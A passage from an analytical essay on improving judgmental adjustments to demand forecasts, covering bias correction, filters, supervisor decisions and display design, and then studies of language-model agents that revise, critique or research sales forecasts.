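Much of this larger gain may have come from fresher data. In the fitted equation, last week's sales had about as much influence as the system's forecast. In Brau and colleagues' study, apparently at the same retailer, the system forecast several weeks ahead. If it did so here too, the comparison is between system forecasts made weeks earlier and forecasts that use last week's sales. A fair test would also update the system's forecast with last week's sales and leave out only the planners' reports.

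*Predictably Unpredictable?* makes that kind of comparison for a different problem, forecasting demand for Canyon Bicycles products with no sales history. It reports that machine learning trained on comparable past products, using only statistical features, had a 24% lower error than experts' forecasts alone. Adding the experts' forecasts as an input reduced the error by a further 14%. If the experts' error was 100, the software's was 76 and the combination's about 65. The experts' forecasts were much less accurate than the software's, but they still added information that the statistical features didn't contain.

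The researchers calculated all the results from existing records, so nobody at the retailer worked under the new rules. Planners might report events differently if they knew the report was their only influence. A planner who wants more stock could report an event every week. The software would then estimate that reported events raise demand only slightly, and would add too little when a real one came.

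### Correcting increases and cuts separately

Some methods need no new input from planners, only a record of their past forecasts and the actual demand. The standard correction for bias, devised by the econometrician Henri Theil, fits a straight line relating past demand to past forecasts and uses it to correct the next forecast. This removes planners' habits of forecasting too high or too low and of exaggerating or understating changes.

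In the 147,000 forecasts that Fildes and colleagues analysed, upward adjustments were more likely to do harm than downward ones, so a correction for bias should probably treat the two directions separately. Applying the same correction to both can spoil forecasts that were already good. For example, if a planner's increases leave forecasts 30 units too high, and the planner's cuts are exactly right and equally common, the average bias is 15 units. Subtracting 15 from every forecast leaves the raised ones 15 too high and makes the lowered ones 15 too low, so the average absolute error is still 15. Subtracting 30 from only the raised forecasts removes the error.

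Mixing different cases may also have contributed to the poor result of quantitative correction in the laboratory. The correction applied one average error to periods with and without events, and participants had to forecast the trend as well.

### Accepting or rejecting each correction

A policy tree also uses the direction of a correction, but to determine what to do with it. It is a decision tree whose questions sort past cases into groups, with one action assigned to each group. The questions and actions are selected to give the largest expected gain in accuracy. Wibowo built one from more than 12,000 forecasts at five supply-chain companies, where managers compared the software's forecast with one from sales and marketing and could keep the software's, use the other, or average the two.

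Two features were enough to choose among these actions: whether the judgment was higher or lower than the software's forecast, and how accurate the software had been. This policy improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 11 percentage points over the baseline. A manager could apply such a tree by hand. For example, the manager might accept cuts, average increases with the software's forecast when the software has a poor record, and ignore increases when its record is good.

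Averaging the original and adjusted forecasts would help the planner whose adjustments are twice as large as they should be. A filter that could only accept or reject adjustments would not help, because making the full adjustments and making none produced the same total squared error.

In *Algorithm-Human-Algorithm*, Chen, Jain and Karamshetty (2023) use a classifier to judge each revision separately. A simpler policy would always allow or always forbid revisions for a product in a given shop, depending on whether people or the model usually forecast it better. The study used data on about 1.1 million transactions from a European retailer. On data it had not learned from, the classifier picked the best available forecast in 14% more instances than the simpler policy did. If the simpler policy were right 50 times in 100, for example, a relative gain of 14% would mean the classifier was right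 57 times.

A filter that chooses the better forecast more often doesn't always produce a smaller total error. Suppose a filter correctly rejects ten useless adjustments of 2 units each and wrongly rejects one correct adjustment of 100 units. It is right ten times out of eleven, but it saves at most 20 units of error and adds 100. A company should therefore choose its filter by the error that remains after filtering, or by the cost of that error.

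Filters can also change what planners enter. Some researchers have proposed a minimum size for adjustments because small ones often do harm, but a planner who knows that the software rejects changes under 10% can enter 10% instead. According to the research review in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, restrictive software has led people to make larger and more harmful adjustments. Asking people to request an adjustment explicitly or give a reason worked better, reducing harmful adjustments while keeping the useful ones.

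### When a supervisor has the last word

Some companies have a supervisor choose between the planner's forecast and the model's. In *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) report two experiments on this choice. In the first, supervisors saw the overall probability that an adjustment improves the forecast. Their decisions were overoptimistic and showed mean anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to an average.

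The second experiment gave separate probabilities for different directions and sizes of adjustment. When these probabilities were far apart, supervisors used the guidance more if it was more detailed. With the level of detail held constant, the gap between the probabilities had no significant effect on how much supervisors used the guidance.

Separate success rates for cuts and increases can be more useful to a supervisor than an overall rate. If 70% of cuts and 30% of increases improve the forecast, and both are equally common, the overall rate is 50%, which gives no reason to prefer either the corrected forecast or the original. A supervisor who knows the separate rates can accept every cut, reject every increase, and be right 70% of the time. But software could apply that rule without a supervisor, who is more useful for finding out what the records can't show, such as whether the customer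 placed the order.

### Showing what the model has already included

A display that breaks a forecast into parts may prevent some bad corrections, leaving fewer to screen out. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* tested such a display with 230 online participants, using a model that adds the parts together to make the forecast. On one screen, the forecast of 70 units for Memorial Day 2016 consisted of a general level of 72, minus 28.4 for the time of year, minus 16.5 because it was a Monday, plus 43.1 for the holiday. Planners who see the last figure can tell that the forecast already includes the holiday, so they have no reason to add it again.

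Participants reviewed two-week forecasts for food products from Walmart's sales data. One group saw only the forecast, another also saw its parts, and a third group could change the parts as well.

| Display | Forecasts changed | Error compared with the model's | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 7% higher | 5.1 |
| Parts visible | 78% | 5% higher | 4.7 |
| Parts visible and editable | 62% | 8% higher | 4.3 |

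The differences in error were not statistically significant, but showing the parts reduced the total size of the adjustments by about a third. Participants who could edit the parts changed fewer forecasts, but their changes were larger and more erratic, since redrawing one weekly pattern can alter the whole forecast. The group that knew least about the model was the most satisfied.

These participants had no outside knowledge, and they earned a bonus for beating the model but faced no penalty for doing worse. The experiment therefore tested whether the display removes noise, not whether it preserves useful corrections. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people did have outside knowledge, and seeing a list of the algorithm's inputs made their predictions more accurate.

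Many machine learning models cannot be split into parts that add up to the forecast. Van Hove (2024) recommends two methods for explaining their forecasts, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides a single forecast among the model's inputs, so a planner could see that the heat accounts for 20 of 60 tubs of ice cream. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single forecast. Van Hove wants planners to have these explanations throughout the review, along with a nudge when they are about to adjust. Both methods explain how a model reached its forecast, but a planner with outside knowledge also needs to see what the model left out. A plain list of inputs shows that more directly.

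### A recall with no precedent

Rules that learn from past corrections work best for events that keep coming back, while a broken-leg cue is by definition rare. Suppose the model forecasts sales of 200 pushchairs next week, and the planner learns of a safety recall and cuts the forecast to zero. The company has never recalled a product before. The methods would give these forecasts:

| Rule | Forecast |
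|---|---|
| Accept the planner's forecast | 0 |
| Average it with the model's | 100 |
| Multiply the adjustment by 0.5, as for past promotions | 100 |
| Human-Guided Learning, with recalls as a new kind of event | 200 |
| Human-Guided Learning, with one code for all events, usually worth +50 | 250 |
| Policy tree | 0, 100 or 200, depending on how past cuts turned out |

Plain adjustment is the only rule here that is sure to handle the recall correctly, though it did worse than the learning methods in both laboratory experiments. Human-Guided Learning has no past recall from which to estimate an effect, so it leaves the forecast unchanged. But if the software uses one code for every event, the method raises the forecast for a product that shops can't sell. The extended version in the patent application has this problem because it records only whether the planner changed the forecast, not in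 which direction. According to the application, the method will be no less accurate than the model when it has too few examples, but in this case it would be less accurate.

A classifier that screens each revision might accept the cut because large cuts have usually improved forecasts, but its prediction would be based on cases that have little in common with a recall. A supervisor could read the recall notice. Displays leave the planner free to act, and a list of the model's inputs would confirm that they include nothing about recalls.

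The simplest remedy is a separate route for exceptions, in which the planner's number goes through unchanged if the planner cites a fact that someone else can check, such as a recall notice or a signed contract. A hunch about spring demand would not qualify. The company can later count how many of the cited facts were true, which makes it harder for planners to use the route for every correction.

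When an uncertain event has no precedent, the planner can estimate its probability and the size of its effect separately. If the company scores forecasts by squared error, a 30% chance of losing a customer who buys 200 units a month would lower the monthly forecast by 60 units. Both estimates may be poor, but keeping them separate lets the company see which one was wrong.

The company should also keep exceptions out of the data used to estimate the software's multiplier. Because the planner's correction for the recall was right, adding it to the record of six promotions raises *k* from 0.5 to 72,000 / 104,000, or about 0.69. The next time the planner enters +120 for a promotion, the software would add 83 units instead of 60.

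## Language models that review forecasts

Planners find many of the facts they use to correct a model in written documents, such as promotion plans, customers' emails, local news and the recall notice that justifies cutting a pushchair forecast to zero. Most forecasting models take only numbers, but a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read text. If it can also use that text to adjust forecasts well, planners keep an advantage only where the facts haven't been written down.

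### An agent that edits a ticket forecast

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecast reviewer built at the Chinese travel company Trip.com. The reviewer is an agent, meaning a language model that uses software tools and chooses its next step based on the results. TimesFM, a numerical model that can forecast a new series without further training, makes the first forecast, and the agent then revises it.

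The agent works in a table with one row per day. The columns hold the date, actual sales, the model forecast and the final forecast, and the agent may change only the last of these. It has four actions:

- copy the model forecast into the final column;
- multiply, add to or cap the forecasts for a range of dates;
- replace the forecasts for particular dates;
- apply a list of revisions prepared separately for several events.

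The software rejects any change to past sales or to the model forecast, so the company can always measure forecast value added. For each revision, the agent must record its evidence and a confidence score. Two strong pieces of evidence that agree justify a score of 0.9, and a single strong piece justifies 0.7.

For New Year 2026, for example, the agent checked the calendar and found that 1 and 2 January were both holidays. It then retrieved the previous year's sales, which were 808 on the 1 January holiday and 1,337 on the next day, a working day. (The researchers rescaled all sales to hide the real volumes.) The model forecast for 2026 showed no holiday dip, so the agent multiplied it by the ratio of holiday to working-day sales, 0.60, which lowered the forecast for 1 January from about 1,010 to about 610.

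### Large gains on twenty days

Liao and colleagues tested the agent on a single series, daily ticket sales on one domestic air route. They compared it with the unrevised TimesFM forecast and with Prophet, a widely used statistical model that they supplied with holiday dates. The longest test covered 126 days from 31 December 2025. These are the average absolute errors, with the figures for ordinary days calculated from the others:

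| Period | Days | TimesFM | Prophet | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Year | 3 | 304 | 241 | 28 |
| Spring Festival | 9 | 743 | 509 | 89 |
| Qingming Festival | 3 | 324 | 199 | 169 |
| Labour Day | 5 | 516 | 188 | 59 |
| Ordinary days | 106 | 204 | 153 | 205 |
| Whole period | 126 | 260 | 183 | 186 |

On the 20 holiday days, the agent's error was 85% lower than TimesFM's and 75% lower than Prophet's. It did worst at Qingming, when it revised only the last of the three days. All its recorded revisions fell on holidays, much as the monitoring role requires. On ordinary days, its error was therefore the same as TimesFM's, a third higher than Prophet's. As a result, the agent was no more accurate than Prophet over the whole period.

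The agent relied on public holidays, which are in every calendar, and based the size of each correction on the same route's sales a year earlier, so none of its evidence was outside knowledge in the strict sense. For Spring Festival, it scaled each day's 2025 value to the 2026 level. A fixed rule that matched holidays by the lunar calendar and copied last year's pattern might have done about as well, but the researchers didn't test one. The results are good evidence that an agent can correct the forecasts of a model that ignores holidays, but little evidence of how it would handle outside knowledge such as an email from a customer.

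Liao and colleagues also tested whether the agent could learn from its own results. After each of two ordinary weeks in January, it stored a note of how far sales had differed from the model forecast. The notes raised its error slightly in the second week, from 172 to 176, and lowered it in the third, from 93 to 60. By then it had notes that sales had exceeded the model forecast by 2.5% in the first week and 18% in the second. Two weeks are too few to show whether such notes usually help.

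### Students against language models in 2023

*Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that compared language models with people. In August 2023, 123 graduate students and five language models forecast sales of 24 products from an Australian food manufacturer. For each product, they all received 24 periods of past sales, a statistical forecast for the next period, and information on whether the product would be on promotion and whether competitors' activity would help or hurt its sales.

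The percentage errors of ChatGPT-4, Bing and Bard did not differ significantly from the students'. ChatGPT-3.5's errors were 15 percentage points higher than the students', and Llama 2's were 9 points higher. Promotions raised the students' errors by about 3 points and ChatGPT-3.5's by about 30, while ChatGPT-4 handled promotions about as well as the students. The comparison is imprecise because each language model forecast each product only once. ChatGPT-4's errors were an estimated 0.7 points higher than the students', but that estimate could easily be off by 5 points in either direction.

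For some promotions, the statistical forecast already included the expected rise in sales. Including it did not significantly help the students or the language models overall. When competitors' activity was also favourable, the students' errors were 4.7 points higher with these forecasts than with forecasts that left the promotion out. Counting the promotion twice would produce this result, but the experiment did not isolate that effect.

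### What newer models can do with a known event

Language models are still weak at extending a series of numbers, but they have become good at using information about the future. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities on 10,000 forecasting tasks from fields such as traffic, electricity and retail. In one condition, the models saw only past values. In the other, they also received a structured description of what was going to happen, such as the start date and size of a permanent rise. The descriptions came from the actual outcomes, so they were always relevant and nearly always right.

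A score of 1 in this table is the error of a forecast that repeats the last season's values:

| Forecaster | Past values only | With description |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 (numerical model) | 0.78 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| MoiraiAgent | 0.78 | 0.50 |

MoiraiAgent did best by combining the two kinds of model. It uses GPT-5.6 Sol to edit a numerical model's forecast with computer code, an arrangement much like Trip.com's. One advantage is that an agent editing an existing forecast can't produce the wrong number of values. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote out medium and long forecasts itself, it produced the right number only about 40% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so about 2% of the time.

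How much a description reduced the error depended on the type of event. Descriptions of lasting changes in level cut it by about two thirds, those of temporary deviations by about 30%, and those of changes in a seasonal pattern by only 6% to 9%. An agent that knows a discount grocer will take a fifth of a shop's sales can lower every forecast by a fifth. A lockdown that makes weekdays more like Saturdays requires many coordinated changes, which are easy to overdo, as happened in the French researchers' Saturday forecasts.

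A company would probably see smaller gains than these. Liu and colleagues kept only tasks that numerical models forecast badly, and the descriptions gave sizes that a planner would seldom know in advance. At JD.com, where the system used real promotion plans and written business experience, the text improved average accuracy only a little.

### Finding the right document

Someone also has to find the relevant text. Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dr-CiK* with 279 forecasting tasks and a collection of more than 10,000 machine-written documents. For each task, they spread the useful facts over several documents and added misleading ones. A misleading document might describe the right event at the wrong place or in the wrong month, or a past pattern that the sales figures contradicted. An agent could rule out all the misleading documents by checking them against the task's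 details or the sales history.

Five research agents searched the collection and passed their findings to a forecaster. With MoiraiAgent as the forecaster, this time running on a small Gemini model, the correct facts reduced the forecast error by 36% compared with no text. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, recovered 28% of the useful facts, and its findings reduced the error by 10%. The other four agents recovered less than 5% of the useful facts, and their findings raised the error by between 18% and 54%. For most agents, more than 70% of citations were to misleading documents.

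On the tasks written by human experts, Codex found 26% of the evidence that explained past values but only 16% of the evidence about the future, which planners need most. The test was deliberately hard and included documents written to deceive. Company files don't usually contain those, but they do contain last year's promotion plan and plans for similar products in other regions, which an agent could mistake for the right one. A company can avoid much of the searching by filing each plan under its SKU, customer and dates, so that the agent opens only the documents that apply.

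### Whether agents repeat planners' mistakes

Trip.com instructs the agent not to count an event twice: "If the baseline already captures an event, skip the revision." The agent also compares the model forecast with sales in the same period a year earlier. The European grocer's planners apparently didn't do this for discounts and weather. The software blocks changes to past sales, but it can't enforce the rule against double counting, so following that rule depends on the language model's judgment. The test rarely required the agent to skip a revision, because TimesFM had missed most of the holiday dips. A better test would have the agent review Prophet's forecasts, which already include a holiday effect, and count how often it cut them again for the same holiday.

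The evidence on how language models handle irrelevant news is mixed. In *CastWorld* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues describe an agent that handled it well. The agent ran on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and was forecasting a week of calls to New York City's service line. It looked up the weather, found only a weak link between rain and past calls, and made no correction for rain. It did revise the weekday pattern, and its error fell by about 10%. Other researchers have found that language models change their forecasts too readily when estimating the probability of events. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), small models given a series of news items changed their forecasts when human forecasters saw no reason to. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because the models gave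 too much weight to rumours.

Language models can also overreact to recent numbers, as people do. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, forecast simulated series that ranged from pure noise to series with lasting shifts. The overreaction was strongest in pure noise. When the model raised its forecast by 10 units there, the new forecast was about 4.6 units too high on average, so its revisions should have been roughly half as large.

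Earlier studies had found that telling a language model to reason rationally did little to reduce this bias. Gao and colleagues instead trained the model on about 30,000 examples of correct forecasts, and the remaining overreaction was no longer statistically significant. The training cost a few hundred dollars. The researchers could calculate the correct forecasts because their series were simulated, but a company would have to train on actual sales, which are much noisier examples. Older models showed a similar bias when ordering stock. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, found that GPT-4 and two other models adjusted their orders toward recent demand more than people do.

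A language model can also monitor forecasts without adjusting them. *The Forecast Critic* (Bhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon, tested this by showing models a graph of past sales and a forecast and asking whether the forecast was reasonable. On artificial series with deliberate errors, the best model scored 0.88 and a human expert 0.97, where 1 means no mistakes. The models had most trouble noticing that a forecast lacked a promotional peak when earlier promotions had clearly raised sales, an error a retailer would especially want them to catch.

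On real Walmart sales, the models at first flagged the vast majority of forecasts as unreasonable. After Bhan and colleagues instructed the models to flag only obvious errors, the share flagged ranged from 2% for one model to nearly 40% for another. The flagged forecasts had a median error 17% to 74% higher than the rest. But some products are hard for anyone to forecast, so a high error doesn't mean that a planner could have improved the forecast. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more selective, but a company still has to decide what rate of false alarms it can accept.

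Current agents don't revise their own forecasts very often. On 48 of Pan and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra revised its first forecast 19 times and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 9 times. Most revisions helped, but Astra's final forecast was worse than its first in 4 cases and DeepSeek's in 3. The agents did better than the grocer's planners, but they were correcting their own drafts, while the planners were correcting a well-calibrated model.

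Pan and colleagues also found the opposite fault. Twelve of 15 language models looked for new information after their first forecast in fewer than a quarter of tasks. An agent that stops looking so early may adjust too rarely. For example, it may miss a recall notice because its first forecast looked plausible.

Any bad habit can do more harm in an agent than in a planner, because a planner with 600 products doesn't have time to react to every week of weak sales, while an agent can revise all 600 forecasts every night. A company therefore needs to score an agent's revisions against the model forecast, as it does a planner's, and it can apply the same filters and multipliers.

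### What nobody writes down

Agents can already reach some of the facts that planners use, but others never become text:

| Fact | Where an agent might find it |
|---|---|
| A safety recall of a pushchair | The public recall notice |
| A street festival near one branch | Local news, if the agent matches the right place and date |
| Empty shelves in June | Stock records, if they are accurate |
| A supermarket's plan to drop a cereal | Nowhere, if the buyer mentions it only by telephone |
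| Early sales of a car part at dealerships | The manufacturer's private records |

The last two matter a lot, because talking to suppliers probably made the car-parts merchants good at judging new products. A language model could have understood what the suppliers said, but it didn't take part in those conversations.

Companies can narrow this gap by recording calls or asking salespeople to write notes, but some knowledge will still be lost. A buyer may warn a trusted contact about a decision only if the warning stays out of any file. A salesperson may also know that a certain buyer threatens to drop the product every spring and never does. If the note contains only the threat, the agent will give the threat more weight than the salesperson would.

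An agent also has to decide how much weight to give what a planner tells it. Trip.com's instructions rank user input below past results and historical ratios as evidence, and assign a confidence of only 0.3 to a user instruction with no other support. This rule is sensible for a hunch about spring demand, but it works poorly when a buyer has telephoned about an event with no precedent, because there are no historical ratios to consult. The form that planners fill in could have separate fields for what they have been told, who told them, and what they think will happen to sales.

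None of these tests compared a current agent with working planners who had their usual contacts. The 2023 experiment came closest, but the students had no contacts, and everyone received the same information. A company could make this comparison by having its planners and an agent separately revise the same forecasts for six months. Planners would mark each correction that relied on information that wasn't written down. The accuracy of those corrections would show how much the company would lose by relying on the agent alone.

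### How far companies have automated planning

Microsoft uses a language model to do part of the reviewer's work. According to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025), the company's planners used to spend several days each month finding out why the demand plan for its computer hardware had changed, often with help from engineers and data scientists. The model now compares the old and new plans and emails an explanation of the differences. It also points out possible errors, which planners check and correct themselves.

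The consultancy Gartner expects full automation to spread slowly. It forecasts that by 2030 only 5% of organisations that automate some supply chain planning will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously (Gibson, 2026, *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth*). Its reasons are the need for human oversight and problems with data and technology. It expects routine decisions such as replenishment to be easier to automate than decisions about warehouse networks or inventory policy.

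Gartner also surveyed 243 senior leaders at large organisations in late 2025, and 83% said theirs had spent at least $3 million on automating planning. The survey measures spending, and the 2030 figure is a prediction, so neither shows how many decisions software makes today.

The answer also depends on what counts as a decision. JD.com already replenishes more than 20,000 products automatically. The European grocer's planners left about 95% of the AI's forecasts unchanged, so if each forecast is a decision, software was already making nearly all of them in 2019. If only choices such as which products to stock or how much safety stock to hold count as decisions, the grocer could look hardly automated.
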